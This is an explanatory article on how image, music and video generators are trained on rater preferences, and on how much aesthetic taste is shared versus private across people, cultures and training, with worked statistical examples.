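# Aesthetic disagreement among raters and how image, music and video generators handle it

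## What are raters asked, and how do their answers shape a generator?

Image, music and video generators turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture, a song or a clip. Developers train them on large collections of existing media, then adjust them so that people like the results. This adjustment relies on raters, who score outputs or choose between them and often disagree about what looks or sounds good.

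Two people can give an image generator the same prompt and want different pictures. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of generated pictures from some 200 people. They then steered identical prompts towards the tastes of different raters. For a prompt describing a tiny New York studio apartment with vines and hanging ferns on every surface, they got darker lighting for one rater and a downward camera angle for another, though the prompt mentioned neither.

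Standard training makes no use of which rater gave which answer. To see why, it helps to follow ratings through the stages in order.

### Choosing what the generator learns from

Ratings affect a generator before it is trained, because they help determine which images it learns from. Developers gather more captioned images from the web than people could review, then discard some of them with an aesthetic scorer, a model that predicts how highly people will rate an image's appearance. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, built a well-known scorer by fitting a linear model on top of CLIP, a network that converts images into lists of numbers. The scorer was trained on ratings from several collections, including 250,000 photographs from a photo-contest website with scores from 1 to 10. LAION then sorted 2.37 billion captioned images by predicted score. Developers used this scorer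 to pick the pre-training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026).

Developers still filter training images by aesthetic score. The data pipeline in *Lens* (2026), a text-to-image model, drops every image that a newer scorer rates below 3, along with blurred, watermarked, badly exposed and duplicate ones, and leaves about 800 million. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that such scorers introduce hidden biases, since a scorer may mark down a picture that the photographer blurred on purpose. They use the scores only to remove extremely poor images, and never to increase the share of high-scoring ones in training.

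Developers then fine-tune the generator, training it further on a much smaller set chosen for its looks. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a set of around 650,000 images, each required to have strong aesthetic quality, clear composition and a well-defined subject. A vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, scores the images for selection. Lee and colleagues pick their set by hand and say they aim to bias the generator towards attractive pictures. They found that beyond a sufficient size, the set's quality matters far more than its scale. Whoever assembles the set decides what the generator will imitate, even if nobody fills in a rating form.

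### What the raters are asked

Most developers collect opinions on the generator's own outputs only after this. In the usual task, called pairwise preference, a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The meaning of "better" depends on the instructions, which vary a good deal.

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) asked raters to weigh aesthetics, fit to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed standard. Before starting, each rater had to match the answers of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the answer went into training. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave raters a strict order of priority: fit to the prompt, structural distortion, texture and then aesthetic appeal. A rater who follows this order compares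 aesthetic appeal only when two pictures tie on the first three criteria. According to Xu and colleagues, pictures from high-quality generators usually do. If so, texture and taste will decide a growing share of new votes as generators improve.

For music, the raters tend to be specialists. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes about 500 prompts, each with four variants of caption and lyrics, and four audio candidates for every variant. Music experts ranked each group of four candidates on musicality, harmony, singing, sound quality and fit to the instructions, all considered together. The pair with the widest gap in each group became a training example, which gave about 2,000 pairs. In *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected separate preferences for musicality, lyric accuracy and fit to the prompt.

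Video evaluations also cover motion. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) evaluates outputs on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the text. In *GenRM-Flow*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) train on pairs of videos for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected on a single chosen dimension of quality.

Some developers ask for scores rather than choices. Maerten and colleagues showed one picture at a time and had 15 people rate each on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". Xu and colleagues collected both scores from 1 to 5 and choices between pairs, and tuned a generator on each. They preferred the results from scores, and reason that a score records how good a picture is, not only which of two is better. Their evidence is a set of side-by-side pictures, which supports little beyond a design decision in one system.

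### From choices to a score

Tuning requires judgements on far more outputs than people can look at. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which predicts from an output and its prompt how much raters would like it. For pairwise preferences the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each output gets a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater picks one over the other:

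    P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Suppose picture A shows the apartment in dim light and scores 1.5, while picture B shows it from above and scores 0.5. The gap is 1 and exp(-1) is about 0.37, so the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. It would be 50% with equal scores and 88% with a gap of 2. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

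In practice, developers know the raters' choices and have to find the scores. For each vote, they compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all votes. Elo ratings, which come from chess and appear on public leaderboards, use the same formula in different units.

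The standard form computes a score from only the picture and the prompt, with no term for who is judging. If one rater votes for the dim room and another for the view from above, the formula treats the two votes as if one person had voted twice and changed her mind. A fitted probability of 73% for A could therefore mean that every rater mildly prefers A, or that 73% of raters firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B.

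Most refinements of the formula still leave out the rater. Ma and colleagues replace the single score with a bell curve, but its mean and spread depend only on the image and prompt. They introduced the spread to account for uncertainty and error in the raters' answers. A reward model that predicts scores from 1 to 5 doesn't include the rater either.

### Tuning the generator

An early method, described in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), rewarded an image generator for scoring well on the LAION aesthetic scorer. That scorer was a tool for filtering training data and was based, by the paper's count, on 176,000 human ratings.

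Many current systems compare pictures made for the same prompt. The generator produces several, and the reward model scores each one. A picture's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four pictures with scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 get advantages of about -1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes pictures like the highest-scoring one more likely and pictures like the lowest-scoring one less likely, usually with a penalty for changing the generator too much from its original version.

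Fu and colleagues set out the policy that this kind of training aims at, following a standard derivation:

    new probability of x = old probability of x × exp(R(x)/β) / Z

Here R(x) is the reward of output x, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the generator used to produce the two apartment pictures equally often, their reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5 multiply the odds in favour of A by exp(2), or about 7.4. When the choice is between those two, the generator now produces A 88% of the time. A smaller β would raise this share.

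Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the generator on the pairs themselves, raising the likelihood of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* applies it to the 2,000 expert pairs. Chen and colleagues use DPO first, because it acts on the overall structure of a song, and then a second method that optimises the reward model's score directly and works mainly on fine detail. They warn that the second method is easier for a generator to exploit. DPO still doesn't account for which rater made each choice, because it is derived by inserting the target policy above into the Bradley–Terry formula, which has no term for the rater.

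Preference tuning can make people choose a generator's outputs more often. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous outputs. They used it, along with several other rewards, to tune the image generator FLUX.2-dev, whose Elo rating on the site rose by 69 points. On the usual Elo scale, the tuned version would win about 60% of votes against the untuned one.

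The other rewards were essential. When Ban and colleagues tuned on preference alone, the preference reward kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then fell. Pictures became more generically decorative and sometimes left out things the prompt asked for. An AI judge chose the preference-only version over the untuned one 51% of the time, compared with 66% for the final version of the full method.

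### Four things a low score can mean

A single score can reflect several things, which helps explain that result. Suppose a rater gives a picture of the apartment a low score. The picture may ignore the prompt by leaving out the ferns, or it may have a technical fault, such as a chair with five legs or garbled lettering on a book. The rater may have clicked the wrong button or not looked properly. The low score reflects taste only if the picture follows the prompt and has no technical faults, and the rater paid attention but simply dislikes it.

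People can mostly settle whether a picture ignores the prompt by looking again, so developers can turn the question into a checklist. Ban and colleagues used a language model to break 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 yes-or-no questions, and rewarded the generator for the share that a vision-language model answered "yes". A general preference score is a poor substitute because it can be low for a picture that does what the user wanted. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that deliberately ask for unattractive pictures. For a prompt that called for poor lighting and missing background detail, the HPSv3 reward model gave 0.17 to the picture that complied and 11.56 to a conventional picture that did not.

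Raters also widely agree about technical faults, though they can disagree about cases such as deliberate blur. Lee and colleagues trained a separate reward model for extra fingers, malformed limbs and distorted text, because general-purpose judges often missed them. Other systems score faults and taste together. The portrait reward of Xu and colleagues checks for wrong finger counts and also rates facial attractiveness, so a low score could mean a sixth finger or a face the raters did not find beautiful.

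A slip is the hardest of the four to tell from taste, because both appear in the data as one rater departing from the rest. Asking the same person again should help, since a stable dislike should recur, unlike a slip, but few large datasets are set up for that. Ban and colleagues filter out careless voters before training. Another source of noise is near-ties, since people rarely give exactly the same number to two pictures they like equally. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs that a rater had scored almost alike, their model's accuracy at predicting which picture the rater preferred rose to nearly 80%. Keeping only high-agreement pairs is a cruder filter, because it removes pairs on which attentive people want different things along with the careless votes.

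### Three ways to serve people who differ

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems for people who differ, instead of for one average person. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that standard preference training treats human variation as noise, and they define three forms an alternative could take. They worked with language models but wrote the definitions to cover other kinds of output.

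The Overton form takes its name from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. A system is pluralistic in this sense if it presents all the reasonable answers to a request. An image generator could answer the apartment prompt with a grid of pictures, such as one dim, one from above, one bright and one as a line drawing. Someone has to decide what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest including any answer that a significant part of the population would agree with, which could mean a very large number of pictures.

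A steerable system reflects a perspective or attribute that someone specifies. Krea 2 does a version of this by letting users supply reference images and set how strongly each one influences the style. A music generator could do it by taking a listener's favourite songs along with the prompt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as a form of steerability, with the individual user as the perspective. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes, such as "what young people like", can reduce the people they describe to a stereotype.

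Under the distributional form, a system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of a group of listeners want an acoustic version of a lullaby and 30% want an electronic one, the generator should produce the acoustic version in 70% of its runs. This suits research that simulates a population, which is the main use Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, but it suits individual listeners less well. A random listener would get the version she wants 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a generator that always produced the acoustic version would satisfy 70% of listeners. Offering both versions would satisfy everyone willing to listen twice. A steerable generator could give each listener the right version on the first attempt if it had some way of knowing who was asking.

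## How much of taste is shared, and how much varies by person and culture?

Information about the user helps a generator only if people's tastes differ in a lasting way. If most disagreement among raters came from fatigue or carelessness, a score averaged over many raters would serve each user about as well as any other. Researchers in empirical aesthetics, the experimental study of what people find beautiful or pleasing, have a method for telling lasting differences from noise, and they have applied it to faces, photographs, paintings and voices.

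### Splitting a rating into parts

The method treats every rating as a sum of five parts:

    rating = overall mean + image effect + rater's leniency + image-by-rater interaction + error

Suppose the ratings in a study average 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Raters as a group give one photograph of a street 1 point more than the average picture. One rater, Anna, is strict and gives everything half a point less than other people do. This photograph reminds her of where she grew up, which adds 1.2 points. She is also in a hurry and rates it 0.7 points lower than she would on another day. Her rating is 4 + 1 - 0.5 + 1.2 - 0.7 = 5.

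The variance of each part measures how widely it spreads across many raters and pictures. The variance of the image effects is shared taste, and the variance of the interaction is private taste. Leniency is harder to classify, because Anna may enjoy pictures less than others do or may only use the scale differently. Either way, her strictness doesn't change which of two pictures she prefers, so researchers often subtract each rater's mean.

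If Anna rates each picture once, a researcher sees only the sum of her fondness for a picture and her rating error, +0.5. To separate the two, the researcher needs raters to judge the same items twice.

In a hypothetical study, the variance left after that subtraction is 1.5, made up of 0.4 from image effects, 0.6 from the interaction (private taste) and 0.5 from error. Two people who rate the same pictures share only the image effects, so their ratings correlate at 0.4/1.5, or 0.27. One person who rates the pictures twice repeats both the image effects and her private taste, so her two sets of ratings correlate at 1.0/1.5, or 0.67. Researchers work in reverse, calculating the variances from the ratings. Comparing different people gives them the 0.4, comparing each person's two rounds gives them the 1.0, and the difference of 0.6 is private taste, which makes up 60% of stable taste (0.6 out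 of 1.0). Without the second round, they would know only that private taste lay somewhere between 0 and 1.1.

The average of 15 raters keeps the whole image effect but divides everything else by 15:

    reliability of the average = 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.1/15) = 0.85

If another 15 people rated the pictures, their average ratings would correlate with the first group's at about 0.85. With 100 raters in each group, the correlation would be 0.97. Cronbach's alpha, which many studies report as a measure of agreement, estimates this kind of correlation between group averages. It rises towards 1 as a study adds raters, even if any two of them agree only slightly.

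Adding raters measures the group's average more precisely, but doesn't bring that average closer to one person's taste. In this example, even a perfectly measured average correlates at only 0.63 with one person's stable taste. If all the components of the ratings follow bell curves, knowing the exact average would let someone guess which of two random pictures a person prefers in the long run about 72% of the time. Two raters would choose the same picture 59% of the time, and one rater asked twice would make the same choice 73% of the time.

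### Faces, landscapes and works of art

Johannes Hönekopp applied this decomposition to facial attractiveness in 2006 and found that only about half of stable taste in faces was shared, though the proportion depended a good deal on how varied the faces were. Earlier research had focused on average ratings and so presented attractiveness as something people largely agree on, according to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024). Hönekopp called the private share of stable taste the "beholder index", which is 0.6 in the example above.

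Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same procedure to compare faces with abstract art. They recruited 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces and came back a week later to do it again. Half of the women rated according to their own taste, with these results:

| Part of the variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
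|---|---|---|
| Image effect (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Interaction (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater's leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Private share of stable taste, leaving out leniency | 74% | 36% |

Any two women's ratings of the paintings correlated at only about 0.2, but Cronbach's alpha was 0.92. A researcher who reported only alpha could have wrongly concluded that the women agreed about abstract art.

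The other half of the women had to ignore their own taste and rate the pictures as people in general would. This was easy for faces, where the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 and the private share fell to 27%. For paintings, the averages correlated at 0.64 and the private share fell only to 68%. The women seem to have had little idea of what others like in abstract art, so asking raters to answer for everyone would probably not remove much private taste from ratings of it.

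In other research, more kinds of image fall between these two. Edward Vessel and Nava Rubin (2010) had people choose between pictures and compared the preferences of every pair of participants. Agreement was 46% for photographs of real scenes and 20% for abstract images, according to Chamberlain's *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (2022). Each participant's own preferences were consistent for both kinds of image, so noise doesn't explain the gap.

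Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, extended the comparison to faces, natural landscapes, architecture and artworks. Bruder and colleagues used the published data to correlate each participant's ratings with the average of everyone else's, and got 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for building interiors, 0.38 for exteriors and 0.31 for artworks. In a large group, the square of such a correlation is roughly the shared part of the variance, or about 72% for faces, 36% for landscapes and 10% for artworks. Chamberlain's figures for the same study are slightly lower, at 66%, 29% and 8%.

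*Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, also describes a second task, in which participants could keep a picture on the screen longer by pressing keys rapidly. Faces again produced the most agreement, followed by landscapes, with very little for architecture or art. For art, a correlation of 0.31 with the average is low but positive, so these people's tastes were loosely related rather than opposed. The institute therefore overstates the disagreement when it adds that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite.

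Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter to everyone's daily life in similar ways, while buildings and paintings don't. The best-supported part of this ranking is that people agree least about abstract images. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed ratings from more than 1,500 Australian twins and found the same. But the twins agreed more about scenes than about faces, the reverse of Vessel's finding.

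Many prompts ask for ordinary things, so everyday photographs may be a closer guide to generated images than abstract art is. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) asked 757 Americans to each rate the beauty of 225 photographs from a set of 900 showing animals, objects, people and scenes. When they split the raters into random halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.976, but the ratings of individual people correlated with each other at only 0.40 on average.

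In a follow-up, 59 people rated a smaller set twice. Brielmann and Pelli concluded that shared taste accounts for 19% of the variance and private taste for 58%. However, they got these figures by squaring correlations between individuals, and in the decomposition above the correlation between two individuals already equals the shared proportion of the variance (0.27 is 0.4/1.5). Without the squaring, shared and private taste each account for about 44%. On the scale that Leder and colleagues use, about half of stable taste in everyday photographs is therefore private, as Hönekopp found for faces.

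More recent work on artworks supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. *Preserved Aesthetic Judgements in Parkinson's Disease* used a statistical model to predict how much people liked paintings and how beautiful they found them. The rater's identity was the strongest predictor of both, ahead of style, symmetry and colour. That effect includes how generously each person rates, so it doesn't measure individual taste alone.

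All these percentages depend on the pictures and the type of question a study uses. Leder and colleagues picked paintings and faces that ranged from disliked to liked, because a uniform set makes private taste look larger. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* confirms that the shared part increases when the faces are more diverse, and when raters answer yes or no instead of using a scale with several points.

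The data behind image generators are unusual because raters mostly compare pictures made for the same prompt, which resemble each other far more than a landscape resembles a car park. If a narrower set of pictures halved the image variance in the worked example from 0.4 to 0.2 and left the interaction at 0.6, the private share would rise from 60% to 75%. In practice, both the image variance and the interaction would probably shrink, and the private share would rise only if the image variance shrank by a larger proportion.

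Average ratings can hide disagreement even about simple patterns. In *Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder*, researchers scrambled a regular checkerboard in steps of 10%, and most participants favoured either the ordered versions or the random ones. Averaging the two groups' ratings can give nearly equal scores at every step, which wrongly suggests that people don't care about order.

### Voices and moving pictures

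The closest musical counterpart to these experiments is a study of singing voices. Bruder and colleagues recorded 22 trained Brazilian singers performing three melodies, each as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speaking the words to an adult and to a baby. In Frankfurt, 62 listeners rated all 330 recordings from 1 to 9, twice, at most two weeks apart. The private share of stable taste was 61% for lullabies and opera and 74% for pop. Cronbach's alpha would have been at least 0.9 for every style.

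Bruder and colleagues expected listeners to agree most about lullabies, which exist across cultures, and least about opera, the most specialised style. Listeners agreed about opera as much as they did about lullabies. One possible explanation is that half of them liked opera, and people who know a style may share an idea of how it should be sung, but the differences between fans and others were not statistically significant. Baby talk produced the highest agreement of all five styles, apparently because many listeners found it annoying, so high agreement does not mean that people enjoyed what they heard.

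Listeners' preferences among the 22 singers depended partly on the style, since rankings in one style correlated only moderately with rankings in the others (0.52). The clips were nine seconds of unaccompanied singing by classically trained women, so the percentages may not carry over to whole songs with instruments. Listeners were also less consistent than the viewers in Vienna. Their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.49 on average, compared with 0.71 for paintings and 0.80 for faces, so a single rating of a voice is a weak guide even to that listener's own taste.

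Taste in film seems to follow the same pattern as taste in still pictures. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* describes models that use colours, edges and similar features to predict how beautiful viewers find a film from moment to moment. A model fitted to some viewers also predicted the responses of others, which requires some shared taste. Its predictions were less accurate for *Loving Vincent*, an animated film made of oil paintings, than for *Home*, a documentary of landscapes filmed from the air.

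### Where private taste comes from

Researchers can compare twins to test whether people are born with different tastes or acquire them. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and non-identical twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar tastes than non-identical twins do, genes probably contribute to taste.

Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues (2015) first tested the face preferences of more than 35,000 volunteers online, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015). They then had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins rate 200 faces. Medical News Today reports that people's preferences agreed about 48% and disagreed about 52% after an adjustment for raters who contradicted themselves. This is very close to Hönekopp's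 estimate of half.

Germine and colleagues measured how closely each twin's preferences matched those of the average person. According to Bignardi and colleagues, genes accounted for 22% of the variation in this measure. Most of the rest came from experiences that twins don't share, even when they grow up together. Random error also makes twins differ, so it can inflate the estimated effect of these experiences.

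Bignardi and colleagues used the same twins' ratings of abstract images and scenes as well as faces. Averaged over the three, ratings correlated at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between non-identical twins, and 0.54 between unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. The researchers had excluded inconsistent raters, which raises all three numbers. Nearly identical genes and a childhood in the same family increased agreement by only 0.10. For abstract images, the researchers found no genetic influence on how typical a twin's taste was.

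### What changes between cultures

Nearly all the figures so far come from single-country studies, which cannot show whether people agree because humans are alike or because they grew up among similar things. Chamberlain makes this point about symmetry, which adults in several cultures prefer. In one experiment, four-year-olds noticed symmetrical patterns as adults did but showed no preference for them, so adults may like symmetry partly because they have seen so much of it.

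Some visual preferences recur across cultures. Chamberlain reports that people prefer curved shapes to angular ones in both cross-cultural research and Western laboratories. Other preferences follow local habits. For example, where people like an object placed in a frame depends partly on whether they read left to right or right to left.

The associations that predict colour preferences vary by culture. American participants tend to like a colour if they like the things that have it, so clear skies make blue more popular and biological waste makes dark yellow less popular. Among Chinese participants, symbolic associations, such as red with revolution, predicted preferences better than liking for objects did. Among the Himba of Namibia, liking for objects did not predict colour preferences at all.

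The best-known test of whether musical taste is shared concerns consonance. Two notes are consonant when they sound smooth or stable together to Western listeners, as they do when their frequencies form a simple ratio such as 3:2. Two neighbouring piano keys played together are dissonant. Since Pythagoras, theorists have tried to explain the preference for consonance through mathematics or biology, which would make it universal.

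Josh McDermott and colleagues (2016) compared people with different degrees of exposure to Western music, including the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. McDermott and colleagues concluded that "consonance preferences can be absent in cultures sufficiently isolated from Western music" (quoted in *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise*).

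Like Western listeners, the Tsimane' disliked roughness, the buzzing that results when two frequencies are too close together. They could also tell harmonic sounds, whose frequencies are multiples of a single one, from inharmonic sounds. Researchers did not find that the Tsimane' hear chords differently from Western listeners. *Embodied Responses to Harmony and (Poly)Rhythm* distinguishes the ability to hear a difference between sounds from a preference for one of them.

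A follow-up in 2020, *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations*, repeated the result with synthetic and sung notes. Listeners in Boston preferred consonant pairs by 1.21 standard deviations for synthetic notes and 0.65 for sung ones. For the Tsimane', the differences were 0.10 and 0.02, neither distinguishable from zero. With about 30 listeners in each group, the experiment could have missed a slight preference among the Tsimane', but hardly one as large as Boston's. Both groups nevertheless tended to hear the same pairs of notes as a single sound.

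Critics have objected to the 2016 study's methods and questioned how far its conclusion extends. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance* also argues that a preference can vary with exposure and still have a biological basis. Later experiments in *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* (2023) found that culture affects what listeners say about rough intervals but not their automatic aversion to them.

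Like the Tsimane', Indian listeners judge consonance differently from Westerners, while Japanese listeners judge it much as Westerners do, according to *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*. Evidence from infants points towards an inborn component. *Development of tonality and consonance categorization ability and preferences* describes findings that newborns process consonant sounds more easily and that Western infants look for longer when they hear them. Easier processing need not mean enjoyment, though, and the same review notes that musical training strengthens the preference in adults. The evidence is consistent with people sharing an aversion to roughness but learning much of their liking for harmony.

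The variance decomposition's split between shared and private taste therefore depends on who is sampled, even if no individual's taste changes. In a study of Bostonians alone, a liking for consonance would count as shared taste. If half of the participants were Tsimane', part of it would move into the interaction term and count as private taste.

### Class, age and training

Taste also varies with upbringing within a country. Pierre Bourdieu, a French sociologist, argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste follows social class. He drew on surveys of about 1,200 people in France in the 1960s, with questions on music, painting, furniture and food. University teachers and artists tended to like Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers tended to like Strauss's *Blue Danube*. Bourdieu also asked which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. A sunset over the sea appealed to people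 with little schooling, while people with more education were more likely to think that cabbages or the bark of a tree could make one.

Bourdieu explained the pattern with cultural capital, his term for the knowledge of art and ease with it that people acquire at home and at school. Children of educated parents learn early to look at how an artist has treated a subject as well as the subject itself, and they come to experience this as their natural taste. Schools and employers then reward it, and people use it, often without noticing, to keep their distance from those below them. On this account, much of what looks like personal taste comes from social class.

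Brielmann and Pelli recorded their participants' income, education, ethnicity and political orientation, and found no meaningful differences in beauty ratings along these lines. This is only a partial test of whether class shapes taste. Their participants were better educated and richer than Americans in general, which makes class differences harder to see. They also rated everyday photographs without captions, while Bourdieu asked about composers and painters whom many of his respondents would hardly have known. Both results could hold if class affects what people know and seek out more than how they react to an everyday photograph. Bignardi and colleagues also cite twin research in which genes contribute to people's interest in music and the arts, and even to broad patterns of cultural taste, which complicates a purely social explanation.

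Most of the evidence on age comes from childhood. Some tastes appear very early. *The edge orientation entropy of natural scenes* (2025) reports that adults' pleasantness ratings, together with a measure of how varied the edge directions in a scene are, accounted for 73% of the variation in how long infants looked at different natural scenes. Because these results are averages over infants and over adults, they show continuity in shared taste but not whether a person's private taste persists. Other judgements change as people grow up. Bruder and colleagues cite research in which ratings of how attractive voices are began to resemble those of adults only at puberty.

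Training appears to make people's ratings more alike. Bruder and colleagues gave their listeners a questionnaire on musical skill and experience. The higher listeners scored, the more closely their ratings of singing followed the group's average, with correlations of 0.33 for pop and 0.40 for opera and lullabies, but there was no such relation for speech. This roughly fits David Hume's view that practised critics set the standard of taste.

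Alternatively, trained listeners' ratings of singing may correlate more strongly with the average because they make fewer errors. This is a harder way to explain findings on chords, where training affects one component of consonance but not another. *Is Harmonicity a Misnomer for Cultural Familiarity in Consonance Preferences?* reports that harmonic chords sound more consonant to musically sophisticated listeners than to others, while the effect of roughness on unfamiliar chords doesn't depend on musical sophistication. A panel of music experts may therefore agree well with each other but overstate how much ordinary listeners care about harmony.

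### How far a label can stand in for a taste

A developer who can't learn each user's taste might use a label such as gender, age or country instead. How well this works depends on how much private taste varies between groups compared with within them. Two groups can differ noticeably on average even when each contains nearly the full range of tastes.

The correlation between the groups' averages, r, is enough for a rough estimate. Suppose a study has two equally large groups, and shared and private taste have about the same variance, as in Brielmann and Pelli's photographs. For each picture, a group's average departs from the joint average by half the gap between the two groups. The variance of these departures, as a fraction of the variance of the joint averages, is what the label can explain:

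    fraction of private taste explained by the label = (1 - r) / (1 + r)

Men's and women's average beauty ratings correlated at 0.94 in Brielmann and Pelli's study. By the formula, gender therefore accounts for (1 − 0.94)/(1 + 0.94), or about 3%, of private taste. A group label would explain half of private taste only if the two groups' averages correlated as weakly as 0.33.

Tastes can differ more by culture than by gender. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* found an average correlation of 0.79 between cultures' rankings of odours. If the same were true of pictures, knowing which of two cultures someone came from would explain about 12% of private taste, four times the figure for gender. The other 88% would be differences between people of the same culture.

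The twin data suggest that even several demographic labels combined would predict little of the variation in taste within one country. Non-identical twins share their age, half of their variable genes, and usually their ethnicity, home town and parents' income. Yet their ratings correlated at only 0.60, compared with 0.54 for strangers matched on sex and age.

Group labels are more useful for particular kinds of content. Brielmann and Pelli's set included 14 pictures of nude couples, and women rated 12 of them more than a point higher than men did. Whether a listener comes from Boston or from a Tsimane' village is a good predictor of whether she will prefer consonant chords. A developer who relied only on the high correlation between group averages would miss both differences, because a few pictures, or one property of a sound, barely affect a correlation across hundreds of varied items.

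## How much do raters disagree in the data that trains image, music and video models?

Psychologists can separate private taste from error because they ask the same people about the same pictures twice. Developers who collect preferences for a generator usually spend their budget on more pictures instead. They gather hundreds of thousands of comparisons, often with one vote on each, and report at most one or two figures for rater agreement. The level of agreement limits how accurate a reward model can be, but what the reported figures mean depends on how the developer calculated them.

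### From agreement to a ceiling on accuracy

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. If raters split three to one on every pair of pictures, each rater sides with the majority 75% of the time. Two raters then both side with the majority in 56.25% of cases (0.75 × 0.75) and both go against it in 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25), so their percentage agreement is 62.5%.

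A standard reward model gives the same answer whoever is judging. Its best strategy is to pick the majority's favourite every time, which makes it right about 75% of the votes. More data or a larger network cannot raise this, because the other quarter of the votes went to the other picture. With p for the chance that a rater sides with the majority:

    agreement = p² + (1 - p)²
    ceiling   = p = (1 + √(2 × agreement - 1)) / 2

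The second line is exact only if all pairs are equally divisive. If raters were instead unanimous about a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, two raters would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), but a model that isn't given the rater's identity could predict at most 62.5% of choices correctly. In general, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the value from the formula.

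The ceiling applies to individual votes. A developer can report an accuracy close to 100% by scoring a model against the majority choice of many raters, or by removing contested pairs from the test, but neither method makes the model better at predicting any one person's taste.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who toss coins agree on half of all pairs, so 62.5% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa, for more, subtract the agreement expected by chance:

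    kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.625 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.25. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for coin-tossers.

The chance level depends on how often raters give each answer. In *LAGO* (2026), four people compared results from two stages of a computer-vision system and agreed 62.7% of the time. Kappa was 0.39 when the researchers recorded the answers as "A", "B" or "tie", but 0.27 when they recorded the same answers as "stage 1", "stage 2" or "tie". The second figure is lower because people mostly favoured stage 2, so two people answering at random in those proportions would have agreed more often.

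Ratings on a scale also need to be corrected for chance agreement. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that three raters gave a picture identical scores about 25% of the time and scores within one point of each other, on a five-point scale, about 85% of the time. If raters picked scores at random, using the middle score 40% of the time, the scores next to it 20% each and the extremes 10% each, all three would match 8% of the time and be within a point 41% of the time. The real raters agreed much more often than that, but the 85% figure overstates their agreement because it includes matches that would happen by chance.

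Krippendorff's alpha handles scales, missing ratings and any number of raters. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

    alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

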